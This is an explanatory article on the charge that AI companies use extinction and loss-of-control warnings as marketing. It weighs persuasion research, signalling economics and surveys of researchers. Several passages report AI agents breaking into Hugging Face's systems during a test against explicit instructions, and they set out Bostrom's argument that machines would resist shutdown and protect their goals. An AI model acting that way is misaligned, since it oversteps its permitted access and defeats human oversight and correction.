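# Claims of AI extinction, loss of control and full automation as industry strategy, and their effect on policy

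## What is the claim that AI companies use fear as a strategy?

The charge that AI companies use fear as a strategy is about how developers of artificial intelligence (AI) talk about their own products. The heads of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude, have both said publicly that AI might end the human race, yet both companies continue to build and sell it. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) compares the two firms to a door-to-door salesman who admits that his microwave oven may wipe out the species. Smith reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI once put the risk of extinction at about 2 percent, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly given a 25 percent chance that AI dooms humanity or that things "go really, really badly".

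Critics argue that these warnings help AI companies, because a machine that could destroy the world must be very powerful, and a company benefits if customers, investors and lawmakers believe it owns one. Defenders reply that the people giving the warnings are frightened, and that saying so does not help their business. Much of the dispute makes little progress because people on both sides fail to separate whether the speakers mean what they say, whether they gain by saying it, and whether it is true.

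### What the companies warn of

An extinction claim is a statement that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. The best-known example is a single sentence that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed on 30 May 2023. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Two months earlier, signatories of an open letter had asked whether AI developers should risk the "loss of control of our civilization", a phrase that Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023) quoted.

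A full-automation claim is a statement that AI will soon do most or all paid work, including AI research. Smith, a critic, parodied the sales pitch on 26 March 2026 as "Our product will make you economically useless, and possibly kill you." The parody shows how a sceptic hears the message rather than what any executive said. Automating AI research, however, is a stated aim. The newsletter Big Technology noted in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that improves itself, which is called recursive self-improvement.

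Speakers often combine these warnings, but each outcome could happen without the others. Machines could take over every paid job while remaining fully under human control. Terrorists could use an AI system they control to kill a great many people. And people could lose control of an AI system that then does serious damage but kills nobody.

### How the warnings reached the public

The extinction claim is older than the companies that now repeat it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then ran a research institute at Oxford, set it out at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine's abilities and aims are independent, so a very intelligent machine need not have aims humans would approve of. He also argued that almost any aim gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off, to protect that aim from revision, to become more capable and to gather resources. His well-known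 illustration is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), the writer Mark O'Connell recalls spending months among Bostrom's circle about a decade ago. He did not believe them, and he points out that they were then a small fringe group and no longer are.

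In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter that brought these ideas to a mass audience. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), the letter drew over 30,000 signatures. It also drew considerable anger from researchers who study the harms AI already does and who thought the letter focused far too much on speculation.

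The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, then published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk in May. This time the signatories included the heads of the main frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models: Altman, Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, also signed. The statement's wording matters to the charge of strategy because the earlier letter called for a pause, which would have set back any company that observed it, while the statement names a priority without calling for any action. A chief executive could therefore sign it and keep training larger models without breaking his word.

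Public discussion of AI extinction then faded. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated the alarm of 2023 as a passing phase, after which people had settled down to using AI for work, school and other everyday tasks. The discussion resumed that summer. In July, during a test, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball says that none of this was new and wonders why it made such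 an impression coming from a junior employee. Within days, critics were again making the accusation of hype.

### Where the charge comes from

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype", which critics now use, in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. It describes criticism that accepts the inflated claims makers make about a technology's power and spreads them by presenting that power as a danger instead of a marvel.

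*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, gives a clear example. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to identify dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But people do not show emotions uniformly, and the software cannot reliably read them. His warning therefore lent support to a false claim that the software works, and a law based on it might ban the software at protests but still allow it in job interviews.

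Merkley had nothing to sell, and criti-hype in this sense is a mistake outsiders make without intending to deceive anyone. Cory Doctorow used the word this way in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, where he scolded the former president for blaming "the algorithm" and so crediting technology firms with powers they lack. When critics apply the word to AI companies, they are making a different accusation, because the company selling the technology is also the one criticizing it. Criticism only counts as criti-hype if the claims behind it are inflated, so anyone who applies the label to an extinction claim has already assumed that AI cannot do what the claim describes, and the label can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

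Critics soon applied this argument to AI doom. On the day of the May 2023 statement or soon after, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). Three weeks later, Vinsel was the guest on VICE's podcast episode *Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all*. In August, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, widening surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat, and wanted regulation to be based on research into such harms.

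Bender and Hanna went further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, arguing that boosters who promise paradise and doomers who predict the end of humanity share a false premise, that AI is a single autonomous force with a will of its own. The book opens at a Senate forum on AI in late 2023. Hanna told the broadcaster KQED that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone there for their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to catastrophe. Hanna found this weird, but it shows that the term had reached the Senate's leadership.

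Neither of them depends on the companies having planned anything. Nicolas Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, describes a plan, or something close to one. He starts with a December 1953 meeting where American cigarette executives agreed to respond to bad news about smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry has always played down its catastrophes. AI executives instead talk up a future disaster, Kayser-Bril argues, because in early 2023 politicians were busy with discrimination, deepfakes and a European law that threatened profits, and a bigger danger made those issues look minor. His main evidence of bad faith is that no executive who signed the pause letter went on to pause AI development.

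That evidence is weaker than it looks. The letter was addressed to all labs, and a person can consistently think that everyone should stop together while refusing to stop alone. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was any secret meeting and thinks it more likely that executives saw that a story was working and promoted it. If so, they could also have believed it.

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, made the latest version of the charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, published on 16 September 2026. He argues that people who talk of extinction are presenting their own work as supremely important and worthy of enormous investment. Such talk also justifies the work, he says, since careful people had better build the machine first if careless people will build it anyway. Seymour grants that Coxon and Hubinger believe every word, so in the essay he claims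 only that honest fear happens to suit their employers. He had earlier made a different accusation on the social network X, where he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a decade-old "PR game", implying that the speakers were putting on an act.

### The opposing view

*Jacobin* published a reply the next day, Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips concedes that the same investors and firms have oversold cryptocurrency and virtual worlds, and that earlier predictions of doom did not come true. But the wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf was real, and Phillips argues that false alarms are a reason to examine the next alarm carefully and a poor reason to assume there is no danger.

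The newsletter Big Technology also disputes the claim, on business grounds. It says politicians used the September warnings to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when OpenAI and Anthropic need fast growth to justify their valuations before selling shares to the public. It concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they failed badly. It adds that employees who speak out can benefit through book deals and podcast invitations, but that this doesn't make them wrong. Smith responds to the objection that anyone who believed in the danger would stop. He thinks most people in these companies are sincerely afraid but feel they have no choice, because they expect Musk or the Chinese Communist Party to build a superintelligent machine if they don't.

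An older rebuttal, in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), deserves less weight. The survey shows that critics were already accusing Musk of raising the alarm to increase sales or win the technical race, and responds that he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. The gift is some evidence that he was worried early, but it comes from one very rich man and leaves open whether his later warnings helped him.

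### Five hypotheses

Most critics move between several accusations without marking the change. Bristow and colleagues come nearest to laying them out, in a list of ways in which talk of existential risk benefits technology companies: publicity, recruitment, investment, influence over regulators, and relief from awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. They report that some researchers want those who warn of extinction to admit these benefits "regardless of the validity of that concern". With sincerity and competition added, the charge divides into five hypotheses:

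1. Insincerity: the speakers do not believe their warnings.
2. Sales: the warnings attract money and customers.
3. Race: the warnings speed up the competition to build more powerful AI.
4. Distraction: the warnings draw attention or effort away from harms that AI does now.
5. Capture: the warnings win rules that favour established companies at the public's expense, which economists call regulatory capture.

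Only insincerity concerns what anyone has in mind. The rest concern effects, and a warning can have an effect that nobody intended.

Whether fear of AI is sincere doesn't determine whether expressing it helps a company's sales. Seymour's essay describes researchers whose honesty about their fears makes money for their employer. It is just as possible for an executive to fake fear to impress investors and end up harming the company by prompting a moratorium on data centres.

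Evidence that fear drives the AI race weakens the claim that the fear is an act, because someone who thinks the technology is harmless may hurry to make money but has no reason to hurry out of fear. In Smith's account, people hurry because they are afraid of what a less scrupulous rival would do with the technology. Seymour tells a similar story about OpenAI, whose founders justified the company in 2015 partly by the danger of leaving the field to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

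Warnings about AI catastrophe can distract from other problems even if they don't increase AI companies' profits. A senator who spends part of a hearing on p(doom), the estimated probability of such a catastrophe, has less time for other issues. People who take the danger seriously can also worry about this distraction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the May 2023 statement, and that October an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security (2023), urged readers not to let apocalyptic predictions "strategically distract" them from more immediate concerns. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said when the statement came out that societies can manage several risks at once. If he is right, a warning might bring in customers without reducing concern about deepfakes.

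Critics often allege both distraction and capture, but the two are in tension. Kayser-Bril complains that talk of the far future helped companies escape strict rules, while capture requires rules strict enough to burden a small competitor. Both can happen together only if lawmakers regulate the remote danger closely and leave present harms alone, which has to be checked law by law. Warnings can also increase sales without leading to capture. After the July break-in, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If the warnings that brought in customers also helped bring on that bill, the established companies made money from them but also put their main project at risk.

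None of the five establishes whether the danger is real. A company that sells flood insurance profits from flood warnings and may exaggerate them, but that doesn't affect whether the river floods. Sincere belief in a danger doesn't make it real either. Many people sincerely but wrongly feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would destroy the earth.

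Seymour also argues about the danger itself, independently of his claims about marketing. He holds that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers describe regularities in its output as goals because the description predicts well, then mistakenly treat those goals as causes that could produce further goals. According to the summary of his essay in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he likewise explains the Hugging Face break-in by saying that engineers had connected the programs to tools and relaxed the safety restrictions, and the programs did what the set-up allowed. Phillips stresses that the agents had explicit instructions to stay off the open web. Seymour may well be right that the programs had no goals of their own, but it is less clear how reassuring that is, since they still broke into Hugging Face's systems.

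## How could a warning of disaster help the company that gives it?

A company normally loses business when it announces that its product is dangerous, so anyone who claims that AI companies benefit from such warnings needs to explain how. Critics have offered several explanations, which differ in whom the warning is supposed to influence (customers, investors, job applicants or other researchers) and in how much evidence supports them.

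### Danger as a sign of power

The simplest explanation is that a warning of disaster makes the technology sound powerful. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Coxon had insisted that his colleagues' fear was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that an honest warning can still work as advertising. He points out that investors who pay record prices want to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history.

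A warning of danger doesn't always make a product more appealing, because the danger may not come from an ability that customers want. Bad brakes, for example, make a car dangerous. Someone who takes warnings about loss of control seriously will think that the software may be very clever but may also not do as it is told, which is a good reason to keep it away from work emails. A warning that terrorists could use AI to design a weapon is better advertising in this respect, because the system in that scenario does what its user asks.

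A warning that AI in general could end the world applies equally to every competitor's AI, so it doesn't help an investor choose between companies. The company that gives the warning takes the blame for the alarm but shares the benefit with its rivals. A warning about one named model avoids this problem.

Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that fear sells chatbots to the public. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they dwell on efficiency and on empowering entrepreneurs. The ones he describes promise ordinary customers convenience, such as help with running a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Investors may respond to grander claims, but then the warnings would be aimed at a much smaller audience than the word "advertising" suggests.

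### Admitting a fault

Another explanation, from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, is that people trust a seller who admits a weakness. Studies going back to the 1940s, she writes, show that people argue more persuasively when they acknowledge the weak points in their case, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. Her example is Sam Altman, who in his twenties told a reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product, and later told a Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong".

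The research she has in mind began with the American army. In 1945 the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield wanted to convince soldiers that the war with Japan would be long. According to the textbook chapter *The Communication*, one group of 214 soldiers heard only the arguments for a long war, another group of 214 also heard the arguments against, and 197 soldiers served as a control group. Neither version was more persuasive overall. The two-sided version worked better on men who initially disagreed and on those who had finished high school, and the one-sided version on men who already agreed.

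Later researchers found that the effect of raising an objection depends heavily on whether the speaker answers it. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* reports that Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 studies with 20,111 participants and found that two-sided messages generally persuade better than one-sided ones. But in pooled experiments, a message that raises an objection without answering it persuades less well than one that never mentions it.

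This means the comparison with AI companies supports the theory less than Olson suggests. "Our product may kill everyone, and nobody knows how to prevent it" raises an objection without answering it, while "Our product is dangerous, so we are letting careful people repair their software first" includes an answer. Olson notes that the companies have moved from the first kind of statement to the second. When Anthropic said in the spring of 2026 that its Mythos model could find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, it also announced Project Glasswing, a scheme with other technology firms to fix the flaws before a wider release. OpenAI accompanied its warnings about lost jobs with a 13-page paper that proposed robot taxes and a public wealth fund. If either company is using the psychology of two-sided messages, these later warnings are much better examples of it than the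 extinction claims of 2023.

Even a well-made two-sided message gains little persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader can make, including whether to present one side or two. The average advantage of the better option, measured as a correlation where 0 means no difference, was typically about 0.10, or roughly 1 percent of the variation in how far people were persuaded. The prediction intervals, which give the range where the result of the next similar study is likely to fall, typically ran from below zero to above it. The option that works better on average will therefore sometimes work worse, and a chief executive could not base a company's plans on such a small and inconsistent effect.

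Also, no experiment covers an admission as serious as a risk of human extinction. When a seller admits a modest fault, the buyer may conclude that the rest of the product is sound. It is hard to see why a buyer would conclude the same about a product that might cause extinction.

### The pull of a warning label

A warning might also attract people because it sounds like a prohibition. Psychologists call this the forbidden fruit effect. They explain it by reactance, the unpleasant feeling people have when someone restricts their freedom, which they can relieve by doing the forbidden thing. The opposing theory, called tainted fruit, is that people avoid what they hear is harmful.

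Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested the two theories against each other in 1996, using violent television. According to *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012), 360 college students, half of them men, read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films. The warning labels were in capital letters between asterisks to make them hard to miss. The results supported the forbidden fruit theory, as the warnings made students more eager to watch the violent films. Warnings also attracted viewers more than labels that only described the content, especially when the warning came from the Surgeon General, the chief public health official of the United States.

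Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the capital letters and sparse descriptions had produced the result. They showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren real DVD and video game covers on a laptop, with or without the usual small age and content symbols. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. An earlier study with real album covers had found that a label about explicit lyrics put young listeners off. Gosselt and colleagues also report that when Bushman and Joanne Cantor pooled the older experiments, warnings had a modest pull on males (an effect size of 0.25) and practically none on females (0.003). The pull grew only between the ages of about 8 and 22, a range that includes few of the people who buy software for a bank.

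A warning can also make people less likely to choose a product without making them want it less. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) divided 360 students into groups that saw cream cheese with a Surgeon General's warning about fat and heart disease, a plain statement of the fat content, or no label. Students who saw the warning wanted to taste the full-fat cheese about as much as those who saw no label, and somewhat more than those who saw only the fat content, though the latter difference fell just short of statistical significance. When they had to pick a cheese to eat, students who had seen the warning chose lower-fat cheese than those who had seen no label. Bushman's explanation is that people can't pretend to be immune to fat, but easily tell themselves that violent television harms only others.

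Evidence from outside the laboratory also points towards the tainted fruit effect, in which a warning puts people off. In *Marketing Violence*, Hamilton (1994) analysed 2,295 films that American networks showed in prime time between 1987 and 1993. Films with a viewer discretion warning had fewer viewers aged 2 to 11 than other films, after he allowed for other influences on audience size. He takes this as a sign that parents acted on the warnings. Lawyers and security officers at large companies are in a similar position to those parents, because they can refuse a product that staff want to try.

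Reactance fits most AI warnings poorly, because the companies don't tell anyone to stay away from the chatbot. It fits better when a company announces a model and then withholds it. A separate psychological idea, commodity theory, also applies to that case. It predicts that people value a thing more when they can't get it or can get it only with effort. Olson recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back an early model, GPT-2, as too dangerous and later released it anyway, and that the only result was more curiosity about what the company was building.

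### Standing and recruitment

A warning might also impress people who don't intend to buy anything. Seymour complains that people who talk of extinction make their own work sound supremely important, which is a point about status as much as sales. In February 2023 Altman called the passage to superintelligence "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became famous, quotes that sentence and argues that such talk gives a few people the authority to speak about everyone's future. Politicians listened to the warnings. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of that year's extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament.

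This kind of standing belongs more to the person than to the company. An executive who warns of catastrophe may get a hearing in parliaments that no ordinary software salesman would, and an employee who resigns with a warning may become well known while the former employer faces hostile questions. A critic who says that "they" profit from the warnings should therefore specify who "they" are. Personal gain might lead an employee to exaggerate, but it doesn't explain why the company would want him to.

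A warning of disaster can help a company more directly by attracting recruits, which Bristow and colleagues list among the benefits to companies. One likely reason is that people accept lower pay or longer hours for work they think matters. Engineers who could work anywhere may prefer a company where they can tell themselves they are keeping a terrible technology in safe hands. The warning also puts off applicants who find the idea absurd, leaving those who share a sense of purpose, which makes the company easier to run.

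But people who believe the work might kill everyone may reasonably refuse to do it, as Coxon eventually did. A warning helps to recruit only those who both fear the technology and trust the company, and the company loses those recruits if they stop trusting it. A sincere warning can therefore help with recruitment, but only as long as the staff think that the company is acting on its fear.

### Expectations that draw in money

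The accounts so far concern individuals, but sociologists of expectations study what happens when many people share a view of the future. A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. If enough investors expect AI to transform the economy, they pay for data centres, which make better models possible, and the better models seem to confirm the forecast. Rivals and governments that fear being left behind add their own money. On this view, a prediction of catastrophe can have the same effect as a prediction of paradise, because both imply that something enormous is coming and that there is little time to act.

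Bareis applies this approach to chatbots. He examined company websites, public statements by well-known technologists and 86 New York Times articles, all from between November 2022 and August 2024, and identified four kinds of rhetoric that kept excitement going. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, journalists panicked over the chatbots' uncanny behaviour, the press portrayed technology giants as locked in battle, and prominent figures spoke of an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling. He borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have. A company that worries publicly about its machine becoming too intelligent is describing a more agreeable problem than a machine that gets its facts wrong.

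Bareis's method can show that doom talk and excitement appeared together, but not that one caused the other. The order of events gives some reason to doubt that the doom talk caused the excitement. By his own account, ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, before the open letter of March and the extinction statement of May. Elon Musk had already called the program "scary good", so there was some alarm from the start, but most of those users probably came because they could type a question and get a surprisingly good answer. Bareis also defines hype as promotion of a value that is exaggerated and implausible. Calling extinction claims hype therefore assumes that they are exaggerated and implausible, which is circular in the same way as "criti-hype".

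Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why the excitement might last. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when the product arrives. What he calls deep hype can sustain attention and investment for years, because its promises are so large and distant that nobody can check them in the present. It also helps that the promises are vague. A new form of insulin can be tested, but a company that promises machines as capable as people can change the product, the date and the definition without giving up the promise.

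He adds that venture capitalists, who fund young companies at high risk in the hope of very high returns, like to back projects that claim to safeguard humanity's future. This lets them treat an extreme gamble as an ethical duty. The warning gives investors a moral reason to fund a technology they think is dangerous, which a purely cheerful forecast couldn't do.

The argument about vagueness applies much better to some warnings than to others. Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. A forecaster who gives a date that close makes it easy for critics to embarrass him if he is wrong. Someone who wants only to keep investors interested would be safer saying that "AI might one day escape our control."

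### Cheap talk and costly signals

All of these accounts depend on the audience believing the warning, or at least being impressed by it. A careful investor would first ask why a company's statement about its own product should count as evidence.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still inform people if speaker and listener want the same thing. A taxi passenger, for example, has no reason to lie to the driver about the address. But a company that wants a high share price and an investor who wants to pay a fair one have different interests. A company with a mediocre model can warn of the end of the world as easily as any other, so the warning doesn't help the investor tell them apart. The extinction statement of May 2023 called for no action, which makes it close to pure cheap talk, and signing it could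 not show that the signatory's company had a powerful model.

Michael Spence described in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act can prove what words cannot. Employers can't see directly which applicants are able. If getting a degree is easier for able people than for others, a degree can reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Suppose that being believed is worth an amount *G*, and that the act costs the genuine type *c₁* and the pretender *c₂*. The act separates the two types when

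*c₁* < *G* < *c₂*.

Only the genuine type then finds the act worthwhile, so anyone who sees the act can tell which type performed it. If *G* is larger than both costs, both types perform the act and observers learn nothing. If *G* is smaller than both, neither does. A high cost is therefore not enough to distinguish the types, because the act must also cost the pretender more than it costs the genuine type.

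Withholding a model looks like such an act, since the company gives up sales. Whether it is one depends on what the company is trying to prove. Suppose, using invented numbers, that withholding a model gains any developer 50 in reputation. A strong developer, whose model many people would buy, loses 60 in sales. A weak developer, whose model few people want, loses 10. One strong developer also cares about the harm a release might do and values avoiding it at 30, which reduces its net loss from withholding from 60 to 30.

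| Developer | Gain in reputation | Lost sales | Value placed on avoided harm | Result of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and careless | 50 | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| Strong and careful | 50 | 60 | 30 | +20 |
| Weak and careless | 50 | 10 | 0 | +40 |

Withholding a model does not prove that it is capable. Of the two careless developers, the weak one would withhold its model and the strong one would not, because the weak one has so little to lose. Changing the gain in reputation does not reverse this. If the gain is below 10, neither developer withholds, between 10 and 60 only the weak one does, and above 60 both do. Whenever only one of them withholds, it is the weak one, so an observer would be wrong to take withholding as a sign of strength.

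Withholding a model can show that a developer cares about the harm it could do. Of the two strong developers, the careful one loses a net 30 by withholding, and the careless one loses 60. The gain of 50 is enough to make up for the first loss but not the second, so Spence's condition holds and only the careful developer withholds the model.

Withholding a model shows that a developer is careful only if observers already know that the developer is strong. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the company is strong and careful or weak and glad of an excuse. An outside test can show which it is. A strong developer can let independent examiners try the model at little expense, while a weak one would have to build a better model to pass, which would cost far more than the reputation is worth. Once the test has shown that the model is powerful, the decision to withhold it is evidence of the company's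 motives.

Olson calls Anthropic's evidence about Mythos unsettling but says it is hard to judge how much of the warning was scaremongering without any insight into the model. Anthropic gave access to some selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, whose engineers could check whether the flaws were real. Their findings are better evidence of what Mythos can do than Anthropic's decision to keep it from everyone else.

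Spence's theory describes listeners who think about the speaker's motives, but many don't. A newspaper reader may come away with the impression that AI is very important. The psychological accounts differ from the economic one on this point. Warnings that are easy to give should help a company least with the people who study it most closely, and professional investors have the most reason to do so.

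### What a warning does to the price of a company

A company that warns of disaster has to weigh the gain from seeming powerful against the loss it would suffer if lawmakers responded with regulation. Like withholding a model, risking restrictions doesn't prove that the model is capable, because a company with a worthless model has less to lose than one with a valuable model.

In this example, again with invented numbers, investors think a firm will be worth 1,000 if AI transforms the economy and 50 if it doesn't. At first they give transformation a 10 percent chance, so the firm is worth 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 50 = 145 before any allowance for regulation. They also see a 5 percent chance of restrictions that would destroy 60 percent of the firm's value, which lowers it by 3 percent to about 141.

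The firm now issues a grave warning. Investors raise their estimate of the chance of transformation to 20 percent, which raises the firm's value before regulation to 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.80 × 50 = 240. They also raise their estimate of the chance of restrictions to 30 percent, which reduces that value by 18 percent, to about 197. The warning has increased the firm's value by about 56, even though investors now consider damaging restrictions six times as likely.

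Suppose instead that investors have heard such warnings before and raise their estimate of the chance of transformation only to 11 percent. The firm's value before regulation is then 154.5, and after the same 18 percent deduction it is about 127, less than if the firm had given no warning. The break-even point in this example is just under 13 percent, so a warning that raises investors' estimate by less than about three percentage points lowers the firm's value.

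The example assumes that shareholders would gain from a transformed economy, but an investor who took an extinction claim literally would also have to count the outcomes in which extinction makes the firm worthless. If the warning persuaded investors that the firm would be worth nothing in a quarter of the transformative outcomes, its value in the favourable case would be about 156 instead of 197. At half, it would be about 115, which is less than before the warning. The warning therefore raises the firm's value only if investors believe the technology is powerful and give little weight to the risk of extinction. The example also leaves out any advantage from rules that hurt competitors more than the firm.

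The effect of a warning depends as much on what investors already believe as on how far their beliefs change. If they already give transformation a 50 percent chance, the firm is worth about 509 before the warning. The same increase in the risk of restrictions would then leave it worse off unless belief rose to about 60 percent, an increase of ten points instead of three. A young, unknown company may therefore profit from a warning that would lose it money a few years later, when everyone already thinks its product is powerful and legislators are the main people left to persuade. In theory, a warning could help or hurt the company, depending on how far real audiences changed their minds about the technology and about the need to restrain it.

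## Do the people who give the warnings believe them?

If people who warn about AI were only pretending to fear it, they would have no reason to start years before there was anything to sell, or to give up money because of the danger, and they would probably sound calmer in private than in public. We would not expect researchers who gain nothing from the pretence to share the fear. And if the pretence were good for business in general, we would expect rival companies to copy it.

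The blogger Scott Alexander and the journalist Garrison Lovely have both used evidence of this kind to argue that the speakers are sincere. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) relies mostly on early statements and on experts outside the companies. Lovely, writing in late 2024, pointed out that most of the biggest technology companies play down the danger. Alexander concludes that the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false". His evidence on sincerity doesn't establish that, because an honest warning can still help a company sell a product or win a favourable law.

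### What they said before they had companies

Elon Musk's warnings about AI were already worrying other executives in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) invited Musk to a meeting that year, hoping to persuade him to tone down the warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

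Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was formally founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while helping to set up the company, he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did.

Dario Amodei's record goes back further, to October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Alexander links to a 62-page transcript from that month in which Amodei debates strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to argue that AI could kill everyone. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety, in a team of two, and hoped competing labs could learn to cooperate. He also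 hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avert an arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept steering the conversation back to how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, at least one senior colleague saw no commercial use in Amodei's fears.

These dates rule out the crudest version of the charge, that executives made up the danger to sell chatbots, because all three men had started giving warnings at least seven years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But someone who believed a warning in 2015 may have stopped believing it by 2023 and kept repeating it because it had turned out to be useful.

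Altman's beliefs are the hardest to determine. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. *The Intelligence Age*, his essay of September 2024, did not mention extinction and named only one drawback, upheaval in the labour market. Lovely attributes this change to the pressure that investors, lawyers and regulators put on founders as their companies grow. A less favourable explanation is that Altman used fear to win support for a young non-profit and stopped when the fear became a nuisance. His statements are consistent with both explanations.

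Altman then changed his tone again. In the late summer of 2026, he told G20 officials that things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted quickly, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In September he agreed with Amodei's call to slow development. By then his own company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave him a reason to sound alarmed whether or not he was. His public statements follow his circumstances too closely to be much evidence of what he believes.

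Amodei has also changed his emphasis, but in a way that doesn't fit the theory that the warnings are a sales tactic. In October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for money, he published a 14,000-word essay on how good life with AI could be, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. If he thought doom attracted investors, he would have had reason to keep stressing the danger. But that is only one essay, and he may have thought investors had heard enough about the danger.

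### Researchers outside the companies

If the fear were only something AI companies say to serve their interests, it should be rare among researchers they don't pay. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its fourth round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, reports 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

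The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 round, and the average was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Alexander adds that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have more priority.

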